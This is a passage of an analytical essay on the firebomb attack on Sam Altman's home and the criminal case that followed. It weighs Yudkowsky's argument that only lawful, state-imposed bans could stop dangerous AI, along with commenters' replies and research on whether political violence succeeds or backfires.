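Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that includes firebombs in American law. California prosecutors added charges of attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, accusing him of trying to kill Altman and a security guard, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with* (2026). On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to the state charges, which carry 19 years to life, according to AP's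 *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*.

By early July neither case had gone to trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) reported that a judge had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, and that Moreno-Gama's lawyer said his client had been suffering from acute psychosis. The lawyer had earlier accused prosecutors of turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder case to please a billionaire. Prosecutors call the attack planned and targeted. Both sides could be partly right, because a person with psychosis can still make plans.

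In June, police were also trying to identify a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, told the authorities that Moreno-Gama was not a member but had posted on its online forum two years earlier, according to SFist's *Young Man Who Came From Texas To Allegedly Kill Sam Altman Is* (2026). One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had heard that PauseAI and another group, Stop AI, had explicitly rejected Moreno-Gama's interest in violence. His lawyer said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures. Altman published a rare photograph of his husband and small child, hoping to dissuade the next attacker.

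### Why Yudkowsky thinks only law could work

Yudkowsky's argument in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* has five steps.

1. Lawful force, in a state that works well, is predictable and avoidable. It comes from a short list of known sources whose rules people can learn.
2. Scattered violence cannot stop AI development, because the industry can replace anyone it loses. If the head of Google DeepMind had a change of heart and tried to close it, Google would appoint somebody else. If one company failed, others would buy the chips it no longer needed.
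3. Stopping part of the research does not save part of humanity. If superintelligence would kill everyone, shutting down 5% of AI research only means that everyone dies slightly later.
4. Only a ban that applies everywhere could prevent this, and only states can impose one.
5. Such a ban need not create a world tyranny, since governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without one.

The first step in the argument concerns the form of the force, not whether the law is good. Yudkowsky gives the example of a peasant who has to hand over two thirds of the harvest and gets little in return. The law is unjust, but the peasant at least knows how to avoid violence, unlike someone whom any stranger with a grievance might attack.

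Yudkowsky wants states to be equally predictable to one another. If North Korea built an unsupervised data center, he would have diplomats say plainly that other countries were terrified and would destroy it unless it closed. He thinks unclear warnings helped cause the Second World War, because Hitler read Britain's polite messages about Poland on his own and mistook them for weakness. A commenter pointed out that Hitler did consult his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who assured him that the British were bluffing and gave him translations from pro-appeasement newspapers. On that account, even a clear warning can fail if a dictator's advisers tell him what he wants to hear, which is a problem for any treaty that relies on threats.

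Even some people who share Yudkowsky's fears doubt the third step. One commenter argued that closing a leading laboratory might give people months to pass laws or make AI safer, and that local restrictions can encourage others to follow. Yudkowsky's claim that partial measures achieve nothing may therefore be too strong. But another commenter distinguished local efforts that help build a coalition from political violence, which makes one harder to build. A worldwide ban needs the consent of many governments and their voters, so an attack that frightened them would probably harm the movement more than any delay would help it.

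Some readers were also uneasy because arguing that violence would not work seems to leave open whether it would be acceptable if it did. Yudkowsky denied meaning this and pointed to an older essay of his arguing that people should distrust themselves when they conclude that a good end justifies a harmful act. A commenter suggested another reason against violence, which is that people still need to trust one another in an emergency, perhaps especially then. This extends the breakdown argument's first premise to private violence. If trust keeps most people peaceful, a campaigner who attacks opponents damages that trust just as a government does when it spies on its citizens.

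### When the state breaks its own rules

In the leading reply to *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, the writer agrees that predictable punishment for breaking shared norms is better than chaotic vigilantism, but disputes that states always punish predictably and private people always act chaotically.

1. What makes force legitimate is that it follows norms people share, not that a state uses it. In the English Civil War of the 1640s, Parliament could justify fighting Charles I because the king was violating those norms.
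2. People can sometimes act together under rules without the state, if they have other grounds for trusting one another.
3. A state can suppress those other grounds for trust. Such a state is hostile to accountability, so its violence is partly capricious, and it makes a habit of exceptions to its own rules.
4. People who have no recourse against it will defend themselves, alone or together.

The writer adds that most people who do so will be deranged and offer confused arguments, because they live without recourse. According to the reply, nobody should expect, or even hope, that saner people will refrain from acting against those who "seem to be trying to kill everyone".

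The writer may be right that people without recourse become more likely to use force, but that is no reason to hope they will. The argument also relies heavily on the word "seem". Experts disagree about whether AI will kill everyone, and a person who acts on how things seem, without answering to a judge or opponent, is as unaccountable as the states the writer condemns.

The English example also supports Yudkowsky more than its author intended. Parliament was an established body that passed measures in public and could tell people what it required of them. Other commenters said much the same of the American revolutionaries, who acted through a congress and claimed specific rights with precedents in English law. A man who draws up his own list of people to kill has no such institution or precedent, and his targets cannot learn his rules, challenge them or comply with them. The reply shows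 that bodies other than a recognised government can use force in a lawlike way, but not that a lone attacker can.

The criticism is more damaging when applied to real states. Yudkowsky limits his claim to a "high-functioning ideal state" and admits that not all countries qualify, yet his ban would have to apply in all of them. Even a state with independent courts can act in ways nobody could have predicted. One commenter suggested that US officials could stop advanced AI without a new law. An old US secrecy rule covers information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment anyone produces it, even outside the government. If officials decided that an AI model contained such information, they could declare the whole model a state secret.

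That might be legal, but AI companies could hardly have known from reading the rule that it would end their business. The Commerce Department's letter about Fable had the same problem. Both examples suggest that a restriction's legal form doesn't reliably show whether people can predict and avoid punishment. A published limit on training runs, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, makes this easier because a developer can count the operations and stop before reaching the limit.

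### Laws that everyone breaks

A commenter from Russia found the distinction between lawful and unlawful violence in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* unintuitive, and later attributed this to how law works in Russia. The commenter quoted a Russian proverb, roughly that the severity of the laws is offset by the fact that nobody has to follow them, and said many Russian laws exist so that people will break them. Fraud is defined so broadly that it covers almost any commerce, and the commenter says prosecutors used that law against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny once he began his investigations. The law against extremism covers humiliating the dignity of a social group, and it also became a crime to call the war in Ukraine a war.

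If everybody is guilty, officials can punish anyone they like and still claim to be enforcing the law. This is the extreme case of selective enforcement, the second premise of the breakdown argument. Partial control usually leads to selective enforcement by accident, but according to the commenter, Russian legislators create the surplus of offenders deliberately.

The comment also contains evidence against the breakdown argument. Before the full-scale war, Russians could mostly avoid violence by not attracting the government's attention, even though the written law gave them no way to avoid it. Opponents of the government considered using firebombs but mostly decided against it, because they thought Vladimir Putin's regime was better at violence and ordinary people would never support them if they started it. Their lack of recourse made them cautious, as it did people in East Germany, which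 also had a strong state.

The commenter doubted whether a law against superintelligence could work in such a country, then thought of a reason it might. After the Russian regulator failed to block VPNs, which let people bypass internet censorship, the government ordered technology companies to cut off customers who used VPNs, and the companies began to do so. A ruler who personally feared superintelligence could probably enforce a ban without respect for law. The ban might be widely enforced, but a programmer falsely accused of breaking it would have nowhere to appeal.

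This affects how a country should write its rules. Nearly everyone would comply with a ban on training AI above a stated number of operations, but a ban on any AI with loosely defined dangerous traits could turn ordinary users and businesses into offenders, as Reason said of the bill by Sanders and Casar. Most American prosecutors would ignore these offenders. But a hostile official could choose which ones to prosecute, and a government could use the ban as a reason to search an opponent's office.

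### Recourse lost through restriction or through inaction

According to the breakdown argument, restriction leads to disorder by taking away people's recourse. The document found on Moreno-Gama expresses the opposite grievance, that AI companies were free to endanger everyone. One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* asked what people should do "when the Law refuses to act", and said that technology companies have the money to corrupt politics and sabotage any effective measure. If people with this grievance turn violent, the lack of restriction has contributed to the disorder.

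This changes how to count the violence that a restriction causes. A ban on large training runs could provoke attacks by people it angers and prevent attacks by people who fear AI, so it increases this kind of violence only if it provokes more attacks than it prevents. Nobody has measured either number. Fable's customers reacted mildly to losing it, which is a little evidence that a short restriction with few losers provokes few attacks.

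However, opponents of AI in the United States in 2026 could demonstrate, publish, sue and vote. A group called Stop the AI Race had recently held a peaceful demonstration outside the headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Sanders and Casar introduced their bill that September. Failing to get a ban by these methods did not mean that a person had no recourse, unless the companies had bought the outcome. The commenter's charge of corruption therefore matters a great deal, but the commenter offered no evidence for it.

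People in other countries have a stronger complaint. Yudkowsky points out that superintelligence would kill people on the other side of the planet from the company that built it. They cannot vote in American or Chinese elections, and their courts cannot easily stop an American company, so they depend on their governments to negotiate for them. An international agreement could give them some recourse, though MIRI's draft gives smaller countries little more than the right to ask for a change.

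The attack is weak evidence for the breakdown argument. It involved one man, who may have been seriously ill and who lived in a country where he could campaign lawfully. The main reply would be that having no recourse caused the illness, but if confused reasoning counts as a sign of missing recourse, almost any attack will seem to confirm the theory. To test the theory, researchers would need to check whether attacks are more common in places or periods where people have less recourse.

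### Whether political violence backfires

Yudkowsky says that statistics show movements with nonviolent doctrines succeed more often, especially where the police function, but he does not cite any. The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which covers 323 major campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. These were mass movements, mostly against governments or foreign occupiers. People may also be more likely to take up arms when the government is so brutal that any movement would struggle.

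The political scientist Omar Wasow (2020) dealt with a similar difficulty in *Agenda Seeding*, a study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5%. To estimate the effect of violent protest, Wasow used the weather in April 1968, when riots broke out in many cities after Martin Luther King's assassination.

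1. Rain keeps people indoors, so places with more rain in the days after the assassination had less violence.
2. Rain in April should not affect how people vote in November, except through its effect on the protests.
3. If drier places then moved further towards the Republicans, the violence was probably the reason.

Wasow estimated that violent protests shifted 1.5% to 7.9% of the white vote to the Republicans in 1968. Richard Nixon won the popular vote by less than one percentage point, and Wasow concluded that the violence probably tipped the election. Newspapers and the public also became more concerned with controlling disorder and less with civil rights.

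The estimate would be wrong if regional rainfall patterns happened to overlap with the regional political changes of 1968, when many white Southerners were leaving the Democrats for other reasons. The wide range, from 1.5% to 7.9%, is another reason not to rely on any single figure.

If Wasow is right, this is a mild case of the reaction argument, in which disorder led frightened voters to support Nixon because he promised order. But the election was normal, and Nixon later resigned when Congress was about to remove him. The United States kept institutions that Italy and El Salvador lost.

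Violence does not always have this effect. *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands, 2019) compared votes on ballot measures before and after the 1992 Los Angeles riot and found that local support for spending on public schools rose. Unrest may therefore win sympathy from people nearby, or bring new voters to the polls, even when it alienates people elsewhere.

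Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of regional politics. Researchers show people real or invented news articles about violent or nonviolent protests and ask how favourably they view the protesters' cause. Orazani and colleagues (2021) pooled the results of many such experiments in a meta-analysis and found that nonviolent protest increased support by 0.25 of a standard deviation. With an increase of that size, the average reader of an article about nonviolent protest would be more favourable than about 60% of the comparison group.

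Violent protest had an estimated effect of −0.04 of a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12. The data are consistent with a small loss of support, a small gain or no effect, so they do not show that violence reduces support. The result does suggest that a movement that chooses violence gives up the gain it could have had from peaceful protest. The commenter who summarised this research under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* made the same distinction, and was 80% confident that violent protest does not work but only 40% confident that it backfires.

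Another commenter thought the research had two flaws. It measures how people react to groups they hear described as violent, but a successful violent group may frighten people out of describing it that way, or direct their anger at its opponents. The research may also suffer from publication bias, since few scholars want to write a paper showing that violence works and few reviewers would want to approve it.

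The experiments don't capture the effects of intimidation, because people reading an article in a laboratory don't fear a visit from the protesters. Italy's Fascist squads benefited from intimidation, but they had rich backers and a state that did not stop them. American police arrested Moreno-Gama within about an hour and a half of the attack, and there is no sign that he had an organisation to carry on without him. Intimidation works when a group can keep threatening people, which is difficult where police do their jobs. Yudkowsky's claim therefore depends on his qualification about functioning police.

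Publication bias is harder to assess. If results favourable to violence went unpublished, the true effect of violence would be somewhat higher than −0.04. But it would have to be 0.29 of a standard deviation higher to match peaceful protest, so a great many results would have to be missing. Bias could also have inflated the 0.25 for peaceful protest, which would make the true gap smaller.

The same commenters argued about the Weather Underground, an American group that bombed government buildings in the 1970s. Some of its former members later got desirable university jobs, which one commenter took as a sign that powerful people approved of their actions. Another replied that the members' careers didn't matter, only whether the bombings advanced their cause. A commenter who thought violent uprisings sometimes succeed gave perhaps the best reason to avoid them, which is that they tend to give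 power to whoever is best at violence, and that person may want something quite different from the people who began the movement.

None of this research covers a single attack on a company's chief executive. There is also no good direct evidence on movements that, like the AI campaigners', are mostly peaceful but include a few people who are not. AI campaigners have more reason than most to avoid the risk, because they want governments to agree to a treaty and cannot frighten every government into it.

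### Pressure on security and speech

Officials responded to the attack mainly through ordinary criminal law. A judge ordered a mental health evaluation at the defence's request and barred Moreno-Gama from contacting or approaching Altman, OpenAI and other AI executives if he ever leaves jail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. That order restricts one defendant, whereas El Salvador's government suspended rights for the whole country after far worse violence.

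Federal officials used stronger language when they announced the charges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026). US Attorney Craig Missakian promised to treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. The acting head of the FBI's San Francisco office said the bureau would not tolerate threats against "our nation's innovation leaders". Neither official asked for new surveillance powers or new limits on speech.

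The terrorism label could still affect other people because it depends on the attacker's political aims, which gives investigators a reason to look at what a suspect read, where he posted and whom he knew. PauseAI has already had to account for two-year-old forum posts. This is a small burden compared with that of Klaus Traube, who lost his job over an acquaintance, but both cases began with a suspect's connections.

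Some people went further and argued that criticising AI at all is "stochastic terrorism", meaning speech that makes violence by some unknown listener more likely. Yudkowsky answers in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that a movement's leaders should and do ask their followers to be peaceful, but that no movement can prevent every act by a disturbed person. If the possibility of such an act were enough to silence people, anyone willing to commit one could decide what everybody else may discuss. Yudkowsky thinks this would be especially dangerous in the case of AI, because models such as Mythos could already do great harm and the public needed to be able to debate the risk.

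He also accuses some supporters of faster AI development of taunting their opponents for not being violent, expecting that an attack would discredit them. A commenter pointed out that at least one of the posts he quoted was a joke making the same point as his essay. It is easy to misjudge what strangers mean online, and officials who policed speech about AI would do so with much worse consequences. They can already use laws against threats to act against someone who publishes executives' addresses and calls for their deaths, without restricting anyone who merely argues that AI could kill us all.
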